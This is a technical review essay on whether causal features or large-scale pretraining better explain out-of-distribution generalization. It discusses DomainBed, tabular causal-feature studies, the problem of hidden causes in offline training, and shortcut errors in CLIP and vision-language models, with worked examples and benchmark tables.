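No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. ERM also beat the best published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect this is because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that rival methods might also improve with these changes.

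In the coloured-digit columns, IRM has a large advantage over ERM only with the oracle, so its original success depends heavily on tuning. Colour helps in the training domains, so tuning on held-out pictures from those domains favours settings that let the network use it. ERM scores higher here than the 17% above because these scores average over all three domains as test sets. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points less than ERM even with the oracle.

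Those six datasets may be a poor test of a causal method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the relation between image and label changes across domains only in the coloured digits. In the others, the domain changes how the images look, but a cartoon of a dog is still labelled a dog. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well in such cases. When people label pictures by looking at them, the label depends on the picture in much the same way across domains, so there may be no unstable relation for IRM to remove.

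Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute more of the failure to the methods. To generalize, a representation must keep all the information in the image about the causal factor. Methods that force representations to match across a few domains can destroy some of this information, and their intended benefit cannot be verified with so few domains. According to their analysis, ensembles, which combine several trained networks, help preserve the information. Ensembles have also beaten ERM by a wide margin.

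### Causal columns against all columns

A tie on DomainBed may occur because causal features are hard to find in pixels. In tables of personal data, the columns already have meanings, so a researcher can select the causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, selected them this way for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The domains were real groups of people or institutions, and the models were standard ones for tabular data, with no large-scale pretraining. The study therefore tests whether causal features carry over better to new domains, but it doesn't test whether pretraining replaces them.

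They sorted the columns using published research and, for some tasks, a doctor's advice. In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking count as causal. Obesity, diet and current smoking are "arguably causal", because a diagnosis may also change them. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

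Models trained on all the columns had the best accuracy in new domains on all 16 tasks, within error bars. Models trained on the arguably causal columns, which include the causal ones, came next. On seven tasks, models trained on only the causal columns did little more than predict the most common answer. Using all the columns also gave a significantly smaller drop in accuracy between domains on seven tasks, although causal features ought to have an advantage on this measure. Causal features had the smaller drop on only one task, hospital mortality, and only because those models predicted the majority answer. On all five tasks with anti-causal columns, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

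Some of the causal sets were very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt judged only 5 of 7,491 columns to be clearly causal, so poor accuracy on that task is unsurprising. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, and on 15 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all columns. On these data, leaving out the non-causal columns generally reduced accuracy somewhat without making it more stable.

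Nastl and Hardt ran IRM and four other causal training methods on the eight tasks with enough domains, and none improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal columns. Algorithms that search for causes in data rarely returned any. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of columns per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, where accuracy improved without the column for the skill being tested, one of the clearest causes in the study.

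### Why the extra features can help

In theory, a predictor based on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. This does not guarantee the best accuracy in the next domain. If that domain is only mildly different, another predictor can do much better.

A small model from Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes this concrete:

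$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + N(0,1).$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a set of non-causal features, and $s$ is the strength of their association with $y$. (The equation has to describe an association; as a structural equation it would make $r$ a cause as well.) In training, $s=1$. Assume that $r$ is unrelated to $x$ and averages zero, that the learner has enough data to estimate $a$ and $b$ exactly, and that $b^\top r$ has variance $V$. In a new domain the squared error is then $1 + s^2V$ with the causal feature alone and $1 + (1-s)^2V$ with all features. For $V = 4$:

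| Strength $s$ in the new domain | Error, causal feature only | Error, all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (association gone) | 1 | 5 |
| −1 (association reversed) | 5 | 17 |

Whatever the value of $V$, using all features predicts better than using only causal ones until the association has lost half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues simulated the two extremes, $s=1$ and $s=-1$, and their results agreed with this at both. In Nastl and Hardt's own synthetic experiments, causal features also did better only after a strong shift. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (Pichler and Hartig, 2023) reports a simulation of lung cancer. Models that used smoking, diet and lung volume predicted best in data like the training data. Lung volume was not a cause of the cancer in the simulation, and models without it did better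 in a simulated randomised trial that broke the old correlations.

Some non-causal features don't shift. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer in two groups of patients with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the two groups, but another may look the same. A predictor that uses both the causes and the unchanged symptom is as invariant as one that uses only the causes, and it is more accurate. Using only causes can therefore discard reliable information.

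Kostin and colleagues also worked out when causal knowledge pays off if a user has a few labelled examples from the new domain. The knowledge supplies a list of candidate feature sets that might be invariant, and the examples help to choose among them. For linear models, this works if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by a margin of at least the order of

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{number of labelled examples}},$$

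provided there is plenty of training data and the inputs do not differ too much. Below that margin no algorithm can reliably exploit the list. Larger causal shifts produce larger margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain differs sharply from the old.

### Disputed labels and untested shifts

Machlanski and colleagues reject the conclusion that causal predictors generalize badly. They re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models. Many columns labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the least stable relation to the answer, while many non-causal columns barely shifted. Because causal mechanisms are supposed to stay fixed, Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the columns were mislabelled or hidden variables affected both the columns and the answer. If an important cause is missing from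 the data, a regression on the observed causes may be unstable.

This reply defends the theory well, but Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. They say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. The reply is less useful to someone choosing columns for a new hospital. If careful researchers with expert advice cannot pick a stable set, the guarantee for the true set has little practical value. One could instead keep whichever columns are stable across the training domains, but that procedure does not need the causal labels.

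Nastl and Hardt add that causal effects may differ between places. Smaller classes may have improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. In such cases, even a complete list of causes would not give a predictor that works everywhere. But they also name tasks where causal methods may have an advantage, such as predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

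### The same benchmark after large-scale pretraining

Methods for domain generalization now usually start from a model such as CLIP, so a high score may come from the method or from the pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues separated the two with an alignment score, measured before any fine-tuning:

$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

The pretrained model turns the image into a list of numbers, $f_I(I)$, and a text with the correct label into another, $f_T(T)$. The score is high when the two lists point in similar directions. The Alignment Hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model will do well on an image if and only if this score was already high before fine-tuning.

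They applied it to five DomainBed datasets, leaving out the two digit sets. They discarded images with scores below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the label was often written in the picture. They split the rest at 0.21 into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" images. These names are a little misleading, because the score measures how well the model matches an image to its label, not whether similar images were in the pretraining data.

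| Method | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains, did slightly worse than ERM on both splits. ERM did worse than no fine-tuning. The best methods, CLIPood and the combination of MIRO and MPA, protect what pretraining supplied by keeping the model close to its pretrained state or averaging its weights. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretrained features instead of learning new general ones.

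The scoring method itself produces part of the gap between the splits. The score uses the correct label, so a low score is nearly the same as an error by the original model, and Teterwak and colleagues chose 0.21 as the cutoff because accuracy starts to climb there. Some low-scoring images are also hard. Even with training on the target domain, accuracy is 15 points lower on the low-scoring split, compared with 28 points lower for CLIPood. But difficulty can't explain the results on camera-trap pictures. On the low-scoring ones, CLIPood reached 19.9%, while a model that had also trained on the target locations reached 83.2%. The animals can therefore be recognised, but neither pretraining nor training at other locations taught CLIPood to do so. The comparison did not include IRM or any similar method, so it is unknown whether a causal method would do better.

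### What a tie can mean

When a causal method only matches ERM, its algorithm may be failing to find the stable features, even if seeking them is the right approach. This happens with the coloured digits, where the designers know that shape is the stable cue. A rule based on shape would score about 75% in every domain, but IRM scores 51.8% without tuning on test data.

The shift may instead be benign. In the small model above, even a perfect causal predictor loses when the non-causal association keeps more than half its strength, so a better algorithm would not help. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) argues that a benchmark is informative about causal representations only if its spurious correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test data. Benchmarks with such reversals do not show a strong positive correlation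 between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Where that correlation is strong, as on the ImageNet tests behind effective robustness, a tie between causal methods and ordinary training is weak evidence against causal methods.

Evidence that the causal principle is unnecessary would have to show ERM matching a predictor known to use the right features on a test where the misleading correlation reverses. Without pretraining, ERM fails this test on the coloured digits, with 17% accuracy compared with 73% for the same method on grey digits. A pretrained model might pass if its pretraining data contained enough counterexamples to the correlation, but the DomainBed averages can't show whether it would, because six of the seven datasets have no known reversal.

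## The argument that hidden causes defeat scale

More varied data could supply the counterexamples that the coloured digits lacked, but in 2022 a group of AI safety researchers argued on an online forum that this would not be enough. They described pretraining as offline ERM, meaning that the model is fitted to a fixed dataset without testing anything in the world. They argued that some causes of the data are missing from the dataset and that the mix of those causes will differ where people use the model, so its predictions there will be wrong however much data it had. They added that people will use these predictions to choose actions, so wrong predictions will lead to wrong decisions. The researchers thought this was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent.

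### Shorts and ice cream

Their example is a dataset that records who wears shorts and who buys ice cream, but not the weather. Among people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream when it is sunny and 25% when it is not. ERM learns the average of the two,

$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9\,q + 0.25\,(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of shorts-wearers who are out on a sunny day. In a town where $q$ is 80%, the answer is 77%. In a town where it is 20%, the answer is 38%. A model trained in the first town will be 39 points too high in the second, and another million records from the first town will only estimate the 77% more precisely. Mixing in records from the second town gives a figure between the two, which is right in neither. The researchers concluded that the training data must either have the same mix of weather as the place of use or carry labels for where each record came from.

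Their formula weights the two rates by the overall chance of sun, but it should use the chance of sun given shorts. Suppose the sun shines on half of all days, and people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. Then the chance of sun given shorts is 80%, and the correct figure is 77%. Using the overall chance of sun gives 57.5%. The argument still holds after this correction, and it covers another case, because $q$ can also change when people's dress habits change and the weather does not.

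The 57.5% figure is the correct prediction for an intervention. If someone put the whole town in shorts, the weather would stay the same, so 57.5% of people would buy ice cream, assuming the sun is the only common cause. If shorts have no effect on appetite, the figure would be the same with shorts banned. But in the records, 77% of people in shorts buy ice cream, compared with only 38% of everyone else. A shopkeeper who relied on a model of those records might give away shorts without selling any more ice cream.

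### Inferring the hidden cause from context

One reply is that the cause is not really hidden, because a network can infer an unrecorded variable if the rest of its input gives clues to it. Suppose a model cannot tell which of the two towns its data describe, and is then given data on five people in shorts on different days, four of whom bought ice cream. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the sunnier town rises from 50% to 86%, and the predicted chance that the next person in shorts buys ice cream becomes 72%. After 20 people with the same share of buyers, that predicted chance is 77%.

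Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, built a training method on this idea. They feed a transformer a sequence of examples from one environment and train it to predict each label from the current input and the earlier ones:

$$y_i \approx h(x_i;\, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The earlier inputs come without labels. Gupta and colleagues prove that with no context the ideal version of this predictor is the same as pooled ERM. With a long enough context it does as well as a predictor that is told the environment, provided that the context eventually reveals whatever matters about the environment. The 2022 argument disputes exactly that proviso, so the experiments are more informative than the proof. They report average accuracy in environments that the models had not trained on:

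| Test | ERM | In-context method, no context | In-context method, 25 examples | Same, but trained on sequences that mix environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting by new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| Digits at new angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Photographs with new corruptions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

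The handwriting result is the clearest support for the reply. Without context, the method does no better than ERM, but giving it 25 unlabelled characters by the same writer adds 8.5 points. On the tumour images and corrupted photographs, the method makes nearly all of its gain without context, so identifying the hospital or the corruption can't explain that gain. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to better features learned in training.

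Grouping matters, because most of the gain on handwriting disappeared when the training sequences mixed writers together (last column). Language pretraining largely keeps the grouping, because the words on a page usually share an author, a place and a topic. CLIP classifies one picture at a time, with no earlier pictures from the same camera to learn from, so the 2022 argument applies to it more directly. Researchers can sometimes recover lost groupings. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) treats the environment of each training sequence as another unknown to optimise.

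However, unlabelled context can't show whether labels have been swapped, since unlabelled pictures look the same whichever animal people call a cow. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for unfamiliar environments covers only those that are closer to a training environment than to its mirror image, in which the two labels are swapped. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a model could use context to focus on a spurious correlation that happens to be strong in the current environment.

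The reply also brings back the need for training data that covers varied environments. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish between recognising a familiar environment from context and learning a new one, and find that both abilities depend on long contexts and diverse training environments. Inferring the hidden cause can itself be part of causal modelling. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) presents an explicit causal method that uses imperfect measurements of a hidden common cause to adapt to a new population. Its advantage over the other methods tested grew with the size of the shift.

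Context can also correct a prediction without showing what an action would do. Twenty shoppers are enough to show that 77% of people in shorts buy ice cream here, but not whether the sun or the shorts are responsible. In answering this reply, the 2022 researchers similarly argued that without labels or interventions, a model may propose hidden variables but cannot check which are correct.

### Whether compression favours the true structure

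Another reply is that low loss does not lead to a confused model, even though the cause is unrecorded. On this view, large models compress their data and spurious links compress badly, so with enough data and scale, the true structure should be the shortest description.

Including a hidden cause can reduce the number of parameters a model needs. Suppose 100 towns differ only in how often the sun shines. A model with a separate joint distribution over shorts and ice cream for each town needs three probabilities per town, or 300 in all. A model with a hidden on/off variable for the sun needs only 104, which are one probability per town plus four shared by all towns (the chance of shorts and the chance of ice cream, each with and without sun).

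If the records are shuffled and the town names removed, three probabilities describe the pooled data completely, while a model that includes the sun needs five, so compression favours leaving the sun out. The compression reply therefore depends on the records being grouped by town, as the reply about context does. The exception is when the text mentions the weather, but then the cause was never hidden, and a language model has very likely been trained on text that links ice cream sales to hot weather. Nobody in the 2022 discussion tested the compression claim, and a network that finds the right structure may still not use it.

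### When a model's own output becomes evidence

The step from prediction to action creates a further problem, which does not require any change in the mix of hidden causes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not on what the expert knew. In those records every opened box contains a prize, so the model correctly learns

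$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1.$$

Then the model chooses a box itself. It has no information, so it picks at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, and the model treats its own random choice as the same evidence. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the probability of each location $\theta$ unchanged:

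$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, \text{box 1})\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In a longer game, the error compounds. Ortega and colleagues modelled a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model counts its own pick as an expert's pick, the probability instead rises to 33%, because the pick multiplies the odds by six and the loss only divides them by three. In one of the three published runs with this error, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In the three runs where the model treated its past picks as interventions,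 it had mostly settled on arm 1 by the end.

Language models generate text in the same way, by adding each new token to the context for the next. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who name a paper's author in writing have usually looked it up, so once the guess is in the context, the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

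The size of the problem depends on how much the context reveals about the hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues note that when the observations already identify the hidden cause, conditioning and intervening give nearly the same answer. For example, if the prompt includes the paper's title page, the model doesn't have to guess. But when the context is uninformative, more demonstrations will not help. If the model opens a different box from the expert, the record of the expert's game cannot show what would have happened next. Another record may begin with the model's choice, but the prize may have been elsewhere in that game. This problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of moves.

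### Correcting the errors by acting

The remaining reply is that training does not stay offline. Developers usually train a pretrained model further, often on its own outputs, before people use it. The 2022 researchers considered the effect of this fine-tuning the most important and most uncertain point in their argument. They objected that more ERM on fresh data might only replace old spurious correlations with new ones. This objection is fair when the new data are more observations, such as records of shorts and ice cream sales, but not when they come from interventions, such as handing out shorts at random and counting ice cream sales.

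Douglas and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten switches had the same solution in every game. The solution for the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew it. A small transformer trained on the experts' games learned that flipping those switches opens the lock, so it overestimated how often its own guesses would succeed. They then gave it a little more training on its own attempts, with the failures marked, which removed most of the overestimate. The KL divergence between its predicted and actual chances of success (zero when the two agree) fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, and a model trained only on random moves succeeded in 0.05% of games, so nearly all of the skill had come from the demonstrations.

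Results from full-size language models are consistent with this but harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, did worse after a faulty one. A page full of mistakes was probably written by a careless person, so a good predictor of human text would continue it with more mistakes.

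Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. The training may have made the models favor correct answers over likely continuations, or the models may attend less to earlier turns because their past reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing the history also helped models without such training, so the experiment doesn't establish that the training itself solved the problem.

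Scale does help with a simpler version of the problem. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice of ten buttons and a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. A 2-billion-parameter model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while a 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. The larger model still settled too early on the best button it had tried. Reinforcement learning on the rewards made the models explore more.

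### The predictive-causal gap

A more recent argument targets the predictive loss itself. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, claims to prove that a model trained to predict will track whatever is easy to predict instead of what is causally relevant, and that scale cannot help. The proof concerns two variables, a "system" $s$ that the modeller cares about and an "environment" $e$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_{t+1} \\ e_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & -0.90 \\ 0 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s_t \\ e_t \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise},$$

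with noise variances of 0.05 and 0.10. An encoder compresses the two variables into a single number, or latent, $y = w_s s + w_e e$, with $w_s^2 + w_e^2 = 1$. The loss is the error in predicting the next value of $y$ from the current one:

$$R(w) = w^\top \Sigma w - \frac{(w^\top A \Sigma w)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix above and $\Sigma$ holds the long-run variances and covariance of $s$ and $e$. Liu counts the encoder as causal only if it keeps $s$ and ignores $e$. That encoder has a loss of 0.174, but an encoder that mixes the two variables has the lowest loss, 0.074.

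The first term of the loss is the variance of $y$, and the second is the part of that variance that the prediction explains. Working out both from Liu's matrices gives a different picture of the winner:

| Latent | Variance | Loss | Share of its own variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.312 | 0.174 | 92% |
| Environment only | 2.525 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Liu's optimum, $0.72s + 0.69e$ | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

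The winning latent predicts almost none of its own variation. Its loss is low because it hardly varies. The correlation between $s$ and $e$ is −0.97, so adding them nearly cancels them out. Low variance reduces the loss, and in this example the latent that minimizes it is almost the least predictable one available. The supplement notes that the optimum coincides with the direction of lowest variance, but presents this as a reason compression does not help. The optimum also puts slightly more weight on the system than on the environment, contrary to Liu's theorem.

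Dividing the loss by the variance removes this flaw, and part of Liu's claim still holds. The best latent is then about $0.48s - 0.88e$, which predicts 97% of its own variation and gives more weight to the environment than to the system. This is hard to call a causal error, because the environment is a real cause of the system and by far the main one. The next value of $s$ depends on $e$ with a weight of −0.90 and on its own past with a weight of 0.05. In Liu's supplement, predicting the system alone has an error of 0.174 from $s$ and 0.050 from $e$, and noise prevents any predictor from getting below 0.050. A causal representation of this process needs both variables. The encoder has to lose information because it has room for only one number, and it could keep both variables if it had room for two.

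Liu's larger experiments have related problems. Liu trained 2,695 neural encoders on this loss and reports errors 99.3% below the best linear encoder's, but describes no constraint on the scale of the neural encoders' outputs. Without one, a network can cut its loss to a quarter by halving its output. In the tests with up to 100 environment variables, the best loss, judging by the reported figures, stays at about 0.10, which is the noise of a single environment variable. The system-only encoder falls further behind because it omits more and more causes.

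In a non-linear simulation, changing the environment multiplied the error of networks trained to predict both the system and the environment by 1.82, but did not affect networks trained to predict only the system. The change also doubled the environment's noise. With Liu's settings, this would multiply the error of even a perfect one-step predictor of both variables by 1.92, while the error of a perfect predictor of the system would not rise. We would therefore expect this difference if each network was scored on the variables it was trained to predict, regardless of what it had represented.

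### What carries over to large models

Next-token prediction and masked prediction score a model on fixed targets, such as words or image patches, so the model cannot lower its loss by choosing a target that hardly varies. Methods that predict their own latents can do this, so they need a safeguard. Large models also have thousands of dimensions, so the system and its environment need not compete for a single dimension. Liu's remaining point is that a predictive loss has no term for what the user cares about. If a cow covers two patches of a picture and grass covers two hundred, a model with limited capacity will lower its loss more by learning about the grass.

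The 2022 argument is more convincing only when the context gives no clue to the hidden cause, the mix of causes changes, and nobody corrects the model afterwards. All three conditions could easily hold for a classifier that reads single scans at a new hospital, but they will hold less often for a language model that has a long record of the case and can test its guesses. Even when they hold, the argument does not favour explicit causal representation learning over pretraining, because a causal method trained on the same records lacks the same information. It would need interventions, environment labels or extra assumptions about the hidden cause, and a developer with the interventions or labels could also use them to fine-tune a pretrained model.

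## Shortcuts that remain in large models

Hidden causes are a problem because the input lacks information about them. A model can also fail when the input contains the information it needs, as when it misclassifies a cow on a beach because it relies on the sand instead of the animal. Diverse pretraining makes such shortcut errors rarer, but measuring how many remain requires a way to distinguish them from ordinary mistakes.

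### What counts as evidence of a shortcut

A low score alone does not show that a model relies on a shortcut. People score 96.1% on the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. These scores give no evidence that a misleading cue caused the failures, so the tasks may simply be too hard for the models.

A test for a shortcut should change the cue and keep the true content fixed. A drop in accuracy is evidence of a shortcut only if it is larger than any added difficulty can explain. For example, a researcher could paste the same cow and the same camel onto grass and onto sand. If sand only makes animals harder to see, accuracy should be lower on sand for both. If accuracy is lower on sand for cows but higher for camels, the model is using the background to identify the animal.

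Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on it. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Land backgrounds helped with landbirds and hurt with waterbirds, so land can't just be a harder background.

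### Animals in unusual places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in natural photographs. For each animal, they collected 300 to 800 recent pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, then removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one small CLIP model, trained on 400 million LAION pictures, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put the pictures with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group.

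The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and 13,100 photographs. The CLIP model used to build it recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole test it fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Other CLIP models had smaller drops:

| CLIP image network | Training pictures | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
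|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Base | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Base | Filtered, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Large | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large | Filtered, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

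Model size affects the drop most. When trained on the same two billion LAION pictures, the largest network has a drop about half the Base network's. Strict data filtering also helps, cutting the drop by almost 6 points in both networks. But training on five times as many LAION pictures cuts it by only 0.9 and 1.6 points. This is what dilution would produce if the added pictures have the same bias. Wang and colleagues report the same patterns for effective robustness.

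Wang and colleagues built the test from CLIP's own errors. Any model will do badly on animals chosen because it got them wrong, and other CLIP models are likely to share some of its mistakes. The model used for the selection lost 30.2 points, while the same network trained on OpenAI's data lost 23.5. Models trained on ImageNet played no part in the selection and generally lost less. The Base network lost 10.0 points when trained on ImageNet, compared with 14 to 21 for its CLIP versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. They say they targeted CLIP on purpose because earlier tests were designed around ImageNet models. That is a fair reason to build the test, but selecting animals this way makes the ranking of CLIP against ImageNet models nearly meaningless, though it affects comparisons among CLIP models less.

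The test's two groups also contain different photographs, so they can differ in more than background. A vulture in a tree may appear smaller than one in flight, or be seen from a different side. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method that isolates the animal from its background, and the gaps for two strong CLIP models trained on filtered data hardly changed from about 10 and 6 points. Size and filtering may therefore have removed more of the background shortcut than the table suggests, and harder photographs may explain much of the remaining gap.

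### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

Newer models connect an image encoder to a language model, which adds its own biases about what pictures contain. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited images of familiar things, giving a puma a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removing a piece from a chessboard. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

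All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17% across seven kinds of image and 2% on animal legs. About 76% of their answers were the ones that would normally be right, such as four legs for the puma. Later in 2025, GPT-5 averaged 31%, largely because it scored 85% on chess pieces, but it scored only 5% on legs.

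This design keeps the cue and changes the true content, so poor counting could also produce low scores. Removing the background tests the cue more directly. It raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Correct answers replaced only about half of the expected answers that disappeared, and other mistakes replaced the rest, so the models were both following a shortcut and counting badly.

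*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) controlled for difficulty by keeping most counts small and testing people on the same images. It used 554 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as ears or wheels. The majority answer of 25 people was correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, with reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, below the open model Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. In 77% of all mistakes on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count.

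Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the animal therefore causes some of the errors. It is uncertain how many, because a model can still recognise a bird from a sharp leg or wing.

The evidence on scale conflicts. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models were more likely to give the answer that fit the usual object instead of the altered picture. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did so 68% of the time, and the 7-billion one 53%. But in *CounterCount*, larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3. Suitable training data seems to help a lot. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, scored 74% on the altered legs in the 2025 test, far above every leading model. Image generators make the same kind of error, which makes altered pictures hard to produce. When asked for an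 Audi with five circles in its logo, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

Reasoning before answering added only 3.8 points for the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried. In the 2025 test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. Models may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them, so the decline doesn't show that longer reasoning reduces accuracy.

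Stronger models gain more from reasoning on a different task. *CueClash* (2026), a test from November, uses scenes in which the two-dimensional image can suggest the wrong answer about a three-dimensional relation. On questions about whether something fits, a misleading image lowered Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy by 32 points at low reasoning effort and by 10 at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading items rose from 33%, which is below chance, to 57%. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that had defeated the previous year's best models. The *CounterCount* scores may therefore understate what the best models can do with reasoning turned on.

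### Missing objects and medical images

A scene can also lead a model to report an object that isn't there, an error called object hallucination. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tested widely used models on edited pictures and found them susceptible to varying degrees. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an object was present in edited pictures. GPT-5 was right 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 62% of the time. Both gave the expected answer 36% of the time.

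Showing the original picture beside the edited one raised GPT-5's score to 65%. In the same setting, two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, scored 21% and 1%. This is consistent with a benefit from scale, though the models differ in many other ways. Better data also appears to help. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports improved performance after weakening the link between objects and their usual backgrounds.

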